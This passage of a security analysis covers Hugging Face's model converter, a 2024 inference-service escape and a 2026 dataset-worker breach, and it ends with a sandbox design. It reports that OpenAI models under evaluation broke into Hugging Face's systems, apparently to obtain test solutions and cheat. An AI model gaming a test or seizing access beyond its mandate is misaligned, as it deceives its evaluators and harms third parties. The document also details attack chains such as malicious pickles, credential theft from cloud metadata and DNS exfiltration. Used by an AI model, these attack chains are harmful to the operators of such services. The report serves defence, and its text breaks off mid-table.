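| Outbound network access | The container had to download models and upload results | The code could send data to an outside server |
| Requests open to everyone | Anyone could help move a public model to the safer format | An attacker could submit a file without special access, and could request conversions of other people's models |

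The service ran in a Space, the same kind of container in which any user of the hub can run code. Hugging Face therefore already had to protect its servers from hostile programs in Spaces. HiddenLayer concluded that most of the risk was to the hub's repositories and their users. The attacker did not have to escape the container, because everything they needed was inside it.

The hub's own scans did not protect the converter either. `convert.py` fetches a list of the repository's files from the hub but does not check whether a scanner has flagged any of them, so it could pass a flagged file to the loader.

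### What happened on the live service

The researchers began with a local copy of the converter. They took AlexNet, an image-recognition model, and added an instruction to print a word. The word appeared in the converter's output, which confirmed that loading the model had run their code.

The conversion then failed because the new file's size differed too much from the original's. HiddenLayer thought the added code was responsible, but the script's size check only rejects a safetensors file that is too large compared with the original. Adding code makes the original larger, so it should make the check easier to pass. The researchers may have compressed the model when they repackaged it, which would have made the original smaller and the check harder to pass.

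The model's code ran before the size check and in the same process, so it could change the running script and disable the check. It could disable every later safeguard in the script the same way, including the comparison of old and new tensors.

Wickens and Schulz next submitted a modified model to Hugging Face's live converter. The bot accepted it and opened a pull request in the researchers' own repository. This was good evidence that their code had also run on the live service, because the local converter had rejected the model until the code disabled its size check.

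For more direct evidence, they made the model send a web request to an address outside Hugging Face. The request came from the system running the converter, which confirmed that an uploaded file could run code on the live service and that the container did not block that connection.

### What the researchers inferred

HiddenLayer's researchers showed that they could run code in the service's container and contact an outside server. They also saw in the service's code that it kept the bot token among the container's environment variables, settings that any code in the process can read. This is strong evidence that they could have stolen the token, though they stopped before trying.

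Any account can propose changes to a public repository, so the token would have been valuable mainly because proposals made under the bot's name would appear official. An attacker with the token could also have worked from another computer and proposed files that had never been through the converter. HiddenLayer does not list the token's other permissions, so the full damage a thief could have done is unknown.

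The researchers also wanted to know whether an attacker could alter other people's conversions from inside the service. This would require changes to the running program to persist between requests. To test this, they built their own Space with the same web-interface toolkit as the converter and included a function that always returned a greeting. They submitted code that replaced the function, refreshed the page and sent a harmless request. The Space returned the altered reply, so it had not restarted.

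An attacker could have replaced the real converter's function for saving the new safetensors file. Each later user would then have received altered weights, with no visible sign of a problem. HiddenLayer did not try this on the live service, where a test could have affected other people's models.

The replica is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the live service would have behaved in the same way. The researchers copied the toolkit, not the whole application, and they refreshed their own page instead of connecting as another user. Hugging Face warns in *Convert weights to safetensors* that the Space can be slow for large models while it is busy converting others. Different people's requests evidently share the same resources, which supports the researchers' conclusion. A change held only in memory would disappear when the Space restarted, but an attacker could submit the malicious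 file again.

Stealing users' tokens depends on the same assumption. Users had to give the service their own token to convert a private repository. A hijacked converter could have stored that token and used it to read every private model and dataset the user could access. HiddenLayer inferred this from the design and did not collect anyone's token.

Some users may have been exposed without visiting the converter's page, because the Transformers library can automatically request a conversion and pass along the user's token. The library probably gained this feature around the end of 2023, shortly before the disclosure. HiddenLayer does not discuss this route.

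The evidence for each part of the attack is as follows:

| Claim | Where the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A submitted model can run code in the converter | Local copy, then live service | Confirmed |
| The bot will open a pull request for a malicious model | Live service | Confirmed in the researchers' own repository |
| Code in the container can contact an outside server | Live service | Confirmed |
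| A change to the program can affect later requests | Replica Space | Confirmed there, likely on the live service |
| An attacker could steal the bot token | Nowhere | Strong inference |
| An attacker could steal users' tokens | Nowhere | Inference that depends on the change persisting |
| An attacker could alter other people's conversions | Nowhere | Inference that depends on the change persisting |

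### How press accounts blurred the evidence

Some reports understated what HiddenLayer had shown. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) reports that the researchers used a local version of the converter rather than the live one, but this is true only of their first tests. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) correctly describes the token theft as possible, but also calls hijacking the hosted service "hypothetically possible", even though HiddenLayer's code had already run on that service.

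The malicious model's code ran while the converter was reading a pickle, so the safetensors format was not at fault. The real bot opened the pull request as part of its normal work. The researchers did not impersonate it, which would have required the token that they left alone. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* therefore overstates the attack when it describes it as a way to compromise Safetensors and reports that the malicious model let the researchers mimic the bot.

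HiddenLayer added to the confusion with a press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), which warns that anyone who entered a token to convert a private repository "is liable to have had their token stolen". The longer technical account shows only that a theft was possible. *Malice in Chains*, a later conference talk by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, lists code execution, token theft and persistence together as things an adversary can do, without separating tested steps from inferred ones.

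HiddenLayer had a commercial interest in the story. It advertises its security products in its press release, and in its technical account it recommends scanning models before using them. That interest is a reason to read its broader claims carefully, but it does not weaken the live tests, which produced a pull request and a web request.

Scanning might have stopped the researchers' first test model, which used a function that nearly every scanner flags, but an attacker could have evaded the scanner with the methods described earlier.

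### Why would an owner accept a hostile change?

A pull request from the converter looked like a security improvement from Hugging Face because it came from SFconvertbot, an official account, and carried the bot's usual reassuring message. Owners were used to seeing these requests without asking for them, so a new one was not suspicious.

Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model* is one such request. The page shows the bot's standard message, then a notice that a user merged the change, with no discussion in between.

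HiddenLayer gives a more prominent example, an image-recognition model from Google that people had downloaded 3,836,972 times in the previous month. The model's owner had accepted the bot's pull request but rejected another that changed the README, a text file describing the model. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the model.

A reviewer can check a README change by comparing the old and new wording, but can't tell what a model will do by reading the millions or billions of numbers in its weight file. An attacker could therefore submit weights with a backdoor as a routine conversion. HiddenLayer's examples of possible damage include a model that helps someone bypass facial recognition and one that generates disinformation.

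Owners can still check a conversion by using a program to load the old and new files in an isolated environment and compare their tensors, which should match exactly apart from the dropped duplicate names. HiddenLayer advised owners to investigate their repositories for tampering, but few owners would have made this comparison before merging.

Casey and colleagues later found a merge rate of 13.9%, which does not support HiddenLayer's claim that owners widely accepted the bot's changes "without dispute". That rate still amounts to about 6,060 merged requests, and HiddenLayer's examples show that large companies accepted some of them.

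An attacker did not necessarily need the model's owner to merge the bot's pull request. According to the bot's message, the widgets on a model's page, where visitors can try the model, will use the converted file even if nobody merges it. Transformers can also load a model from an open pull request. It checks that the bot opened the request, but that would not have stopped someone who had stolen the bot's token or taken over the converter.

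### What the download figures mean

HiddenLayer reported that the bot had made 42,657 contributions to the hub by February 2024. In its press release, the company called them pull requests and said that any of them could have been compromised. The figure measures the bot's activity, not how many models an attacker had changed. It also exceeds the number of models that accepted the bot's changes, because owners left most of the requests unmerged.

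The other figure is 16,342,855 downloads in one month. HiddenLayer took the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft, then added up the downloads of those that had merged a change from the bot. The total shows how far a successful attack on a popular model could have spread. It does not count people, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. Some of the downloads may also have used the original PyTorch file.

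HiddenLayer also mentioned that Google and Microsoft had a total of 905 models on the hub, but only some of those repositories had accepted the bot's changes.

Neither company is known to have received an altered model through the converter. HiddenLayer asked whether someone might have hijacked the service before its researchers did, but presented no evidence of an earlier attack. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because a hijacked conversion would produce a pull request that looks the same as a normal one. Hugging Face could have compared every converted file with its original, or searched the container's records for unexpected connections, but there is no public report that it did either.

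### What did Hugging Face change?

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut down the converter or add safeguards. Neither Security Boulevard nor The Hacker News quotes a reply, and no public statement from Hugging Face about the disclosure has been found. A June 2024 list of discussions on the converter's Hugging Face page includes several reports of failed conversions, but no title mentions the hijacking.

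By March 2026, `convert.py` on the live Space was using the restricted loader that Trail of Bits had recommended three years earlier. A user's copy of the Space already used it in June 2024. Since HiddenLayer's code had run on the live service before February 21, Hugging Face probably made the change within a few months of the research. The timing suggests that Hugging Face was responding to HiddenLayer, but nothing in the public record connects the two.

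The restricted loader blocks the attack as HiddenLayer carried it out, but most of the surrounding design appears to be the same. According to the Space's file history on Hugging Face, `app.py`, the program behind the converter's web page, last changed when it moved to a new version of its interface toolkit. An earlier copy of the history dates that move to about late 2023, before the disclosure.

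The current script also handles the untrusted file and the token in the same process. A single function downloads the model, has it loaded and then opens the pull request, with access to the token throughout. If a malicious file got past the restricted loader, its code would have access to the token too. Hugging Face may have limited the token's permissions, replaced it or restricted the container's network access, but the public code wouldn't show these changes.

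A later security incident led Hugging Face to change how it handled tokens more generally. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reports that the company advised users to replace their keys and tokens, made fine-grained tokens the new default, and planned a key management service for secrets stored in Spaces. Fine-grained tokens limit an account's access to chosen repositories and actions. These measures are relevant to a bot whose token is in a Space, but ITPro does not connect the incident with the converter or report any change to the bot's own token.

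The converter remained in use, and Hugging Face's documentation still recommended it in October 2025 as the easiest way to convert a model. An undated copy of the bot's Hugging Face profile shows a counter at 51,307. If that counter measures the same contributions as HiddenLayer's figure, the bot had made about 8,650 more than HiddenLayer reported.

Hugging Face was slower to fix the copy of `convert.py` in the safetensors library on GitHub, which people can run on their own computers. *Free Hugs*, a review by the security firm Checkmarx, found that this copy still used PyTorch's ordinary loader. At the time, PyTorch had not yet made the restricted loader its default. The copy included the warning from 2023, but a user could skip it with a command-line option. Checkmarx pointed out that an attacker could include that option in a model's installation instructions, where a user might copy it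 without noticing.

The two copies may differ partly because Hugging Face maintained them separately, so a fix to one would not automatically reach the other. In a September 2025 GitHub discussion, Cyrilvallez (2025), a Hugging Face engineer who was copying an update from the Space to the library, wrote that they had thought the script existed only on the Space.

The change of default that mikaylagawarecki announced has since made it safer to run an old copy of the script with a recent version of PyTorch, because PyTorch now uses the restricted loader when a script doesn't specify a mode. The hosted converter turns the restriction on explicitly, but it still needs an up-to-date PyTorch. On a version with the `weights_only` flaw published in April 2025, a malicious model could again have run code in the same environment as the bot's token.

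## What happened when uploaded files reached shared production systems?

HiddenLayer's researchers found the bot token inside the converter's container, so they didn't need to leave the container. In two other cases at Hugging Face, an uploaded file let someone get from a container to the servers around it. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, demonstrated this on the hub's inference service in April 2024. In July 2026, an intruder did it starting from a worker that reads uploaded datasets.

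Both services ran on Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a group of servers called a cluster. Each server, or node, may run containers from different customers. The node also has its own identity for communicating with the cluster and the cloud provider, and this identity usually has far more permissions than a customer's container should have.

### A malicious model on the inference service

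The inference service runs models that users upload. Wiz tested how well it isolated those models from one another. Its researchers copied GPT-2, changed the copy so that loading it would run their code, and uploaded it as a private model. When they requested a prediction, the service loaded the file, which gave them control of the process.

They then made a version of the model that replaced some of the service's own Python functions in memory. It answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when a prompt contained a chosen keyword.

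Scanning did not prevent this. According to Wiz, Hugging Face let users run a pickle model on its servers even after its scanners marked the file as dangerous, because many people still relied on PyTorch pickles. Wiz does not report whether the scanners flagged its upload, but under that policy a flag would not have stopped the model from running.

### What Wiz could reach

The inference service ran on Amazon's cloud, where each server can contact an internal metadata service for information about itself, including temporary credentials. The researchers' container could contact this service too. They used the server's credentials to list the cluster's containers and obtain secrets that would have let them move further into the cluster.

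Wiz describes this as a container escape but does not mention a flaw in the kernel the container shared with its host. The container had network access to a service intended for the node. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service.

The researchers ran code, took on the node's role and read secrets on the live service. They write that they "could gain cross-tenant access to other customers' models" but do not report opening any, so this access is a well-supported inference. The flaws were in the infrastructure that ran the uploaded models, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* places them in the models themselves.

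Wiz also tested Spaces, whose owners can supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building and starting a container. The researchers found the environment "quite restrictive and isolated" once the container had started, but code that ran during the build could contact an internal registry, which stores finished container images.

That registry also held other customers' images, and the researchers could download or overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy. Hugging Face had isolated the running application much better than the build that produced it. An uploaded model can pass through several services, and good isolation in one doesn't show that the others are well isolated.

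### Hugging Face's reply in 2024

Wiz shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them, and the two companies worked on fixes together. For the metadata problem, Wiz recommended a newer version of the service with a hop limit, which restricts how many network steps a reply can travel. A low enough limit lets the reply reach the node but not a container one step further away. For the registry, Wiz recommended requiring authentication and limiting who could use it.

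Hugging Face replied that it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit". It also said it had separated and strengthened the parts of its platform that use models, but did not describe the individual changes. Wiz wrote that Hugging Face was still undergoing its annual penetration test, in which testers attack a system with permission, to confirm that the fixes were sufficient. Neither company's account includes the results. Hugging Face had begun using Wiz's products, so both companies had a reason to present the work as a success.

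Much of Hugging Face's reply concerns pickle. The company considered banning the format or doing nothing, but chose to keep accepting pickle files while scanning them, showing warnings and offering safetensors as an alternative. It did not rule out ending support later. A ban would have stopped the altered GPT-2 file, but not the attack on the build process, which used no model file. The 2026 intruder also did not need a pickle file.

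### How a dataset exposed the worker's secrets

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on a processing worker. On July 21, OpenAI said the intruder was a group of its own models that it was testing for cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

The disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code. Hugging Face corrected this on July 27 in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one flaw returned the contents of local files and the other ran code. The correction matters because the worker's secrets had leaked through the file-reading flaw, and a defence against code execution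 would not have stopped that leak.

That flaw involved HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers that Keras also uses for models. With a feature called external raw storage, an HDF5 file can describe a table and give the location of another file that holds the numbers. For example, a laboratory could keep its measurements in one large file and describe parts of them in several small ones. When a program reads a small file, the HDF5 library fetches the numbers from the large one.

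When an HDF5 file refers to other files, the HDF5 library reads them with the permissions of the program using it. Heber (2026), executive director of The HDF Group, the organization behind the format, explains that the intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files that referred to files on the processing server. Hugging Face's worker read those files and returned their contents through the hub's programming interface. The contents included the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held secrets and tokens.

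None of the intruder's code had to run for this to happen. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* calls it a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted program to misuse its authority. The library worked as documented, and the feature involved had existed since HDF5 1.0.0. The mistake was letting an untrusted file determine what a worker with access to secrets would read.

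When a dataset referred to outside data, Hugging Face's loader could fetch it only from web addresses on an allowlist. The security firm Elastic reports that this blocked earlier attempts to reach the cloud metadata service. However, the allowlist did not restrict access to files on the worker's own disk.

The flaw that let uploaders run code was in the same loader, which treated text from the dataset's configuration as a Jinja2 template. Jinja2 is a Python library that fills in templates and evaluates the expressions in them, so an uploader could write an expression that ran Python code in the worker.

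### From one worker to several clusters

The intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to passages quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In them, Hugging Face lists the weaknesses as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and considers them familiar problems that a capable human attacker could also have exploited.

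Once the intruder's code was running in the worker, the loader's allowlist no longer constrained it, so the code could contact the metadata service directly and obtain the node's cloud credentials. Callahan (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* that no cluster policy prevented the intruder from starting a container with control over its node. The intruder also used a fixed password from the worker's environment to log in to an internal database.

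The intruder then used a stolen credential for a shared internal connector to reach other clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error had given the connector's account administrator rights, so this one credential gave the intruder control of several clusters. noze reports that the intruder also reached Hugging Face's internal network and gained permission to change its source code.

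Hugging Face found far less damage than this access would have allowed:

| System | Access the intruder gained | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Contents of five datasets | No other customer content accessed |
| Dataset service's database | Could read it | No changes; network records ruled out bulk copying |
| Source code | Could change it | No unauthorized changes |
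| Container images and published packages | Possible route through the source code | Files matched their expected fingerprints |
| Public models, other datasets and Spaces | None reported | No evidence of tampering |

The intruder also saw records of searches made through the dataset service. In an earlier description quoted by skybrian-links, Hugging Face said the five datasets contained solutions to security challenges used in AI testing. In a later version quoted by Schneier on Security, it said only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to those challenges.

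These findings come from Hugging Face, the company that suffered the intrusion. It worked with outside forensic specialists, but noze points out that the timeline is not an independent analysis. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the intruder could have had write access without leaving unauthorized packages, and that some data could have been taken without bulk copying. Comparing package fingerprints provides stronger evidence than searching for suspicious activity, because an altered package would no longer match.

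Hugging Face believes the intruder was trying to get the challenge solutions to cheat on a test. The intruder may therefore have accessed few datasets because its aim was narrow rather than because containment worked. Someone who wanted to alter popular models or distribute malware could have tried to use the same access to the source code.

### What Hugging Face changed in 2026

The July 16 disclosure lists the company's immediate repairs, while noze and Callahan describe further changes from the later timeline. Together they match most of the weaknesses:

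| Weakness | What it gave the intruder | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The loader followed references to local files | The worker's secrets and source code | Different handling of external references |
| The loader evaluated templates in uploads | Code execution in the worker | Hugging Face closed this path |
| Containers could contact the metadata service | The node's cloud credentials | A block on that access across the cluster |
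| The cluster allowed containers with control over a node | Control of the node | Stricter rules for what the cluster accepts |
| One connector credential worked on several clusters | Administrator access to those clusters | Separate credentials for each cluster |

Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their own access tokens. Several security tools had produced warnings during the intrusion, but according to noze, nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

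Replacing a stolen password stops the thief from using it, but a new password stored in the same place would be exposed to the next flaw of this kind. Neither the disclosure nor Callahan's list mentions removing secrets from the dataset worker's environment. In its timeline, Hugging Face lists short-lived credentials as a priority. These would shorten the time a stolen secret is useful.

### Why a dataset worker is good evidence about model converters

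Like a model converter, a dataset worker uses a library to interpret an untrusted file and makes the result available in another form. Elastic describes the compromised process as a conversion worker. The later stages of the intrusion depended on the worker's credentials and network access, so a malicious model could have led to them as easily as a malicious dataset.

In February 2026, five months before the intrusion, *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, described the same kind of file-reading flaw in Keras. A crafted `.keras` model could use an HDF5 external reference to read files on the computer that loaded it. The flaw affected versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1, and Google rated its severity 7.1 out of 10.

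The first fix was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), dated July 1, explains that Keras still did not check for virtual datasets, an HDF5 feature that makes data from other files appear to be part of the current one. The remaining flaw affected `.keras` models and `.h5` weight files. The security firm Rapid7 lists versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 as fixed.

A converter with either flaw could copy private data into its output. If a model's weights referred to a local file, the converter might read that file's bytes as numbers, store them in a tensor and publish the result. The output could still be a valid safetensors file with no code. As with other reading errors, comparing its tensors with those in memory would not reveal the problem.

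The remaining Keras flaw is narrower, because a virtual dataset can refer only to other HDF5 files. An attacker could not use it to read a password from an ordinary settings file. On a shared converter, though, the other HDF5 files might include models that other customers had uploaded.

Hugging Face's `convert.py` reads PyTorch files rather than HDF5, so these flaws would not affect it directly. None of the accounts describes an attack of this kind on a model converter. The template flaw also depended on how the dataset loader handled configuration files, so a converter would share that weakness only if it evaluated templates from a model's repository.

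The HDF Group nevertheless asked developers of converters and file viewers to consider the same risk. It recommends rejecting external storage unless a service needs it, and applying similar controls to virtual datasets, links to other files and plugins. Heber adds that file-inspection tools should identify external references without following them. Otherwise a scanner could read the files that the references were meant to expose.

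### Did the sandbox fail, or were the secrets already inside?

The table compares these cases with the converter hijack. It lists the Space build and the inference service separately because Wiz found different routes out of them.

| Service | Valuable secrets already inside? | Did the boundary fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Converter, February 2024 | Yes, the bot token and any tokens users supplied | The attack did not require an escape |
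| Inference service, April 2024 | Wiz reports none that it needed to get out | Yes, through the metadata service |
| Space build, April 2024 | Wiz reports none | Yes, through the shared registry |
| Dataset worker, July 2026 | Yes, passwords and tokens in its environment | Yes, through exposed metadata and excessive permissions |

The dataset worker had both problems, and its secrets leaked even though its container was intact. A microVM would not have protected them, because the worker was allowed to read its own environment. Removing the secrets from that environment would have kept the database password from the intruder, who could still have used the template flaw to run code and contact the metadata service.

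In Wiz's attack on the inference service, the researchers did not need a password from inside the container because they could obtain the node's identity from outside it. Removing secrets from the container would not have blocked that route.

According to public descriptions, the intruder and the researchers both used services or permissions that should not have been available to an untrusted file. Neither case depended on breaking the kernel's separation between a container and its host, so stronger kernel isolation alone would have done little if the metadata service and other internal systems had remained reachable.

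In 2024, Wiz warned Hugging Face that containers could access the metadata service. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked that access across the affected cluster only after the 2026 intrusion. The earlier fix may have covered only the systems that ran models, or a later change may have undone it. The public accounts do not show which happened.

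## Where should the sandbox sit, and what should it hold?

The process that opens an untrusted file should hold no credentials, have no network connection and run on a machine with no access to the hub's production systems. Other processes can do the work that needs a network or a credential, as long as they never load the file as a model. Hugging Face's public converter still opens the file and does this other work in a single process, which also holds the bot token.

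No model hub has published a converter that separates these jobs, so the case for separating them rests on reasoning from the three incidents, not on tests. That reasoning is consistent with Hugging Face's conclusions from the 2026 intrusion. According to a passage quoted by skybrian-links, the company's priorities include "narrow trust boundaries" and blocking access to cloud metadata.

### One conversion in four steps

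Suppose someone requests a safetensors copy of the two-layer model described earlier, stored in a public repository as `pytorch_model.bin`. A scheduler looks up the repository's current commit and starts four processes in turn. It passes files along but never reads their contents.

The fetcher downloads the file from that commit and records its hash. It treats the file as plain bytes and saves it on a disk that later processes can read but not change. If a model is split into several files, the fetcher must also read the index that lists them and should accept only file names that the hub lists for the same commit. Using one commit throughout avoids the error in `convert.py` that can combine one version's index with another version's weights.

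**Open.** The scheduler creates a new sandbox with the downloaded file on a read-only disk and a second, empty disk for the result. The opener interprets the pickle and writes a safetensors file with the model's thirteen numbers, which take up 52 bytes. The scheduler destroys the sandbox when the opener finishes or exceeds its time or memory limit.

Hostile code may have written to the second disk, so the operator's machines should not mount it as an ordinary file system. A malformed file system can trigger bugs in the kernel that reads it. The opener can instead write the safetensors file straight onto the disk, starting at the first byte. The header shows where the file ends. With an 8-byte length field, a 304-byte header and 52 bytes of tensor data, this file would end after 364 bytes, and the scheduler would copy only those bytes.

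The checker runs in its own sandbox because both the original file and the converted one may be hostile. It compares them without loading the pickle, then returns a verdict and the hash of the file it approved.

**Publish.** The publisher confirms that the file has the approved hash, then opens a pull request. It takes the repository name from the original request and uses a fixed title, message and file name, so nothing the opener wrote can change where the file goes.

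| Process | Can read | Can write | Can contact | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | The repository's files at one commit | The input disk | The hub's download servers | None for a public model |
| Opener | The input disk and the conversion software | The output disk | Nothing | None |
| Checker | The original file and the new one | A verdict and a hash | Nothing | None |
| Publisher | The approved file and the request | One pull request | The hub's upload servers | A short-lived token for one repository |

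Hugging Face's converter used the bot's token for public models and the user's token for private ones. In the divided service, the fetcher would get permission to read the private repository, the publisher would get permission to propose a change to it, and the opener would get neither. The service should discard any user token that arrives with a request for a public model, as can happen when the Transformers library makes the request.

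### Keeping the opener empty

A credential left in the opener can leak even if the operator blocks the network, because network blocks often have gaps. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes one in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked web requests but allowed DNS queries, which computers use to look up the addresses of websites. Researchers at the security firm Check Point hid data in the names they looked up and received commands in the replies. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026. A sandbox with no network interface does not have this gap.

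Data can also leave in the converter's output. During the July 2026 intrusion, the intruder received the results of its commands through Hugging Face's programming interface and through datasets it controlled, according to the timeline summary on Schneier on Security. A converted model is a public file containing millions of numbers, and hostile code could hide a password in a few of them. The checker might detect this, but keeping passwords out of the opener is safer.

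Some credentials are present without anyone adding them for the job. By default, Kubernetes gives each container a service-account token, which identifies the container to the cluster. Elastic lists reading this token among the intruder's actions. An operator has to turn this default off for the opener.

Using a new sandbox for each file prevents the persistence that HiddenLayer demonstrated on its replica, because a hostile model could then corrupt its own conversion but not the next user's. An operator can save time by keeping unused sandboxes ready, as long as none handles a second file. This also works for models split into several files, because `convert.py` already converts each file separately.

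The opener also doesn't need the cloud metadata service. Blocking that service can cause problems elsewhere, since Microsoft points out that AI containers often have legitimate reasons to use it. For example, a container may use it to get permission to read stored data. The opener reads from and writes to attached disks, so blocking the service there should break nothing. The fetcher and publisher may need a cloud identity, but each can have its own, with few permissions.

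The opener's machines should have no credentials for the hub's production clusters. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) attributes everything the 2026 intruder did after first running code to credentials, including the connector credential that worked on several clusters. A converter's operator can reduce this risk by putting the opener in a separate cloud account.

*The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security firm Anzenna, lists several controls outside the sandbox that worked during that intrusion. The node's cloud role blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, the hub's main database accepted connections only from approved sources, and a rule in the build system stopped a malicious build script. The opener's host needs the same kind of restrictions, because a sandbox can fail.

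### A token for one repository

Hugging Face has offered short-lived publishing tokens since June 2026, when it announced the feature in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). "CI" refers to services such as GitHub Actions, which build and publish software automatically. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains the exchange:

1. The repository's owner specifies which outside project may publish there, and can also specify the branch and workflow.
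2. When a job runs, the build service issues a signed statement that identifies it.
3. The hub checks the signature and compares the statement with the owner's settings, which must match exactly.
4. The hub returns a token that can write to that repository and no other. It expires after 60 minutes.

An ordinary access token works until someone revokes it. HiddenLayer believed the stolen bot token would have allowed pull requests to any repository on the hub. If a token instead covered one repository and expired after an hour, a thief could damage that repository for at most an hour.

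The conversion bot could not simply switch to this system. Someone with write access to a repository has to set it up, and the bot serves many owners who never requested a conversion. The token also permits direct changes, while the bot only needs to propose changes. Finally, the hub attributes these uploads to a special system user. Transformers accepts a public model's conversion only if the bot's account opened the pull request, so it would ignore conversions uploaded this way.

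Hugging Face could build an internal version that lets the publisher open one pull request in one repository. Its storage system already works similarly. The *Xet documentation* describes time-limited tokens for reading or writing, which a program can get only if it already has that access to the repository and branch. Hugging Face's other options suit the bot less well. Its *User access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens for production use, but somebody has to choose the repositories in advance. Hugging Face (2026) also offers service accounts that work only through such tokens, but these are for organizations that manage their own repositories.

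The service that issues the publisher's tokens would need authority over every public repository, which would make it a more valuable target than any single token. It should therefore accept requests only from the scheduler and never receive a model file.

Even a short-lived token is unsafe in the same sandbox as a hostile file. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the 2026 intruder logged in to an internal database six minutes after taking control of a node. A 60-minute token would have been valid for long enough. PyPI's *security model*, which covers a similar system for Python packages, warns that short-lived tokens still need protection from theft. The publisher should request its token only after the checker approves the file, and cancel it once the upload finishes.

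### Which steps would these rules have stopped?

The table shows which step each rule would have stopped in each incident. HiddenLayer did not steal any tokens or alter other people's conversions, so its column includes steps an attacker could have taken.

| Rule | Converter, February 2024 | Wiz's tests, April 2024 | Dataset worker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials in the opener | Theft of the bot's and users' tokens | None | Leak of the worker's passwords and tokens |
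| No network for the opener | Contact with an outside server | Contact with the metadata service and image registry | Contact with the metadata service |
| One sandbox per file, then destroyed | Changes to later conversions | None | Continued use of the same worker |
| Short-lived token for one repository | Pull requests to other repositories in the bot's name | None | None |
| No access to cloud metadata | None | Theft of the node's identity | Theft of the node's identity |
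| No shared cluster credentials | None | None | Movement to other clusters |
| Separate output check | Publication of altered weights, in most cases | None | Possibly the return of local files |

Removing network access would have interrupted all three incidents, but it is the hardest rule to apply outside a converter. An inference service has to receive prompts and return answers, though it can usually block connections that the model starts. A Space build has to download packages, so it needs a list of approved addresses. The access controls that Wiz recommended are a better fix for the registry.

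Blocking network access would not have stopped the file-reading leak in 2026. The news site Forkast concludes that network controls cannot help when the flaw is in how a program processes local data.

A restricted loader or a parser prevents a file from running code, and the seven rules only limit the damage if the loader or parser fails.

### Is a stronger sandbox enough?

Neither gVisor nor a microVM would have protected the bot token in 2024. Even if Hugging Face had run the converter in a flawless microVM, the model's code could still have read the token without escaping. The microVM would also have allowed the outgoing connection, because the converter needed the network to download models.

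HiddenLayer called sandboxing "a great first step" but similarly argued that arbitrary code, even in a sandbox, should not run in the same application that performs an important community service.

A stronger sandbox helps with a different problem, which is a hostile file escaping the process that opens it. Suppose an operator runs all four processes in ordinary containers on one server. Even if the opener holds no credentials, a hostile file could use a flaw in the shared kernel to take over the server and read the publisher's token from memory. If the opener ran in a microVM, the attacker would also have to break through the virtualization layer. If the publisher ran on another machine, even a successful escape would not directly expose its token.

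The choice of sandbox can depend on how the opener reads pickles. If it uses the ordinary loader, every hostile file can run code, so a microVM is worth the extra memory and hardware virtualization it requires. A parser that calls no functions leaves an attacker much less to exploit, so gVisor may be enough. gVisor slows system calls, but a converter spends most of its time copying a few large files, so the delay should be small.

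### Treating the output as untrusted

If hostile code takes over the opener, it also controls the new file and could disable any check running in the same process. The checker therefore needs to run in a separate process and assume that the new file may be malformed.

The checker should look for several problems found in the 2023 safetensors audit. Dahlgren and colleagues found that two programs could read the same file differently if its header contained the same name twice. Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, a popular Go reader keeps the first, and Hugging Face's library rejects the file. The checker should reject it too, along with any file that has data after the last tensor.

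The auditors also found that the library's size calculation could overflow. A tensor with 4,294,967,296 rows and as many columns would have 2⁶⁴ entries, one more than a 64-bit whole number can represent. The result wraps around to zero, so a huge tensor could appear to need no data. The checker should use arithmetic that reports an error on overflow.

The library also accepts infinite values and "not a number", a code for invalid results. Some harmless models may contain these values, so the checker should test whether they were in the original instead of banning them outright.

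A well-formed file can still contain the wrong numbers. The checker can test for this with hashes, because the PyTorch archive keeps its raw numbers in entries that contain no code. It hashes each of those entries, then hashes each tensor's bytes in the safetensors file and looks for matches. The two-layer model has four entries. The letters in the last column stand for their full hashes:

| Archive entry | Tensor | Numbers | Bytes | Hash |
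|---|---|---|---|---|
| `data/0` | First layer's weights | Eight numbers | 32 bytes | A |
| `data/1` | First layer's biases | 0.5, −1 | `00 00 00 3F 00 00 80 BF` | B |
| `data/2` | Second layer's weights | 2, 0.25 | `00 00 00 40 00 00 80 3E` | C |
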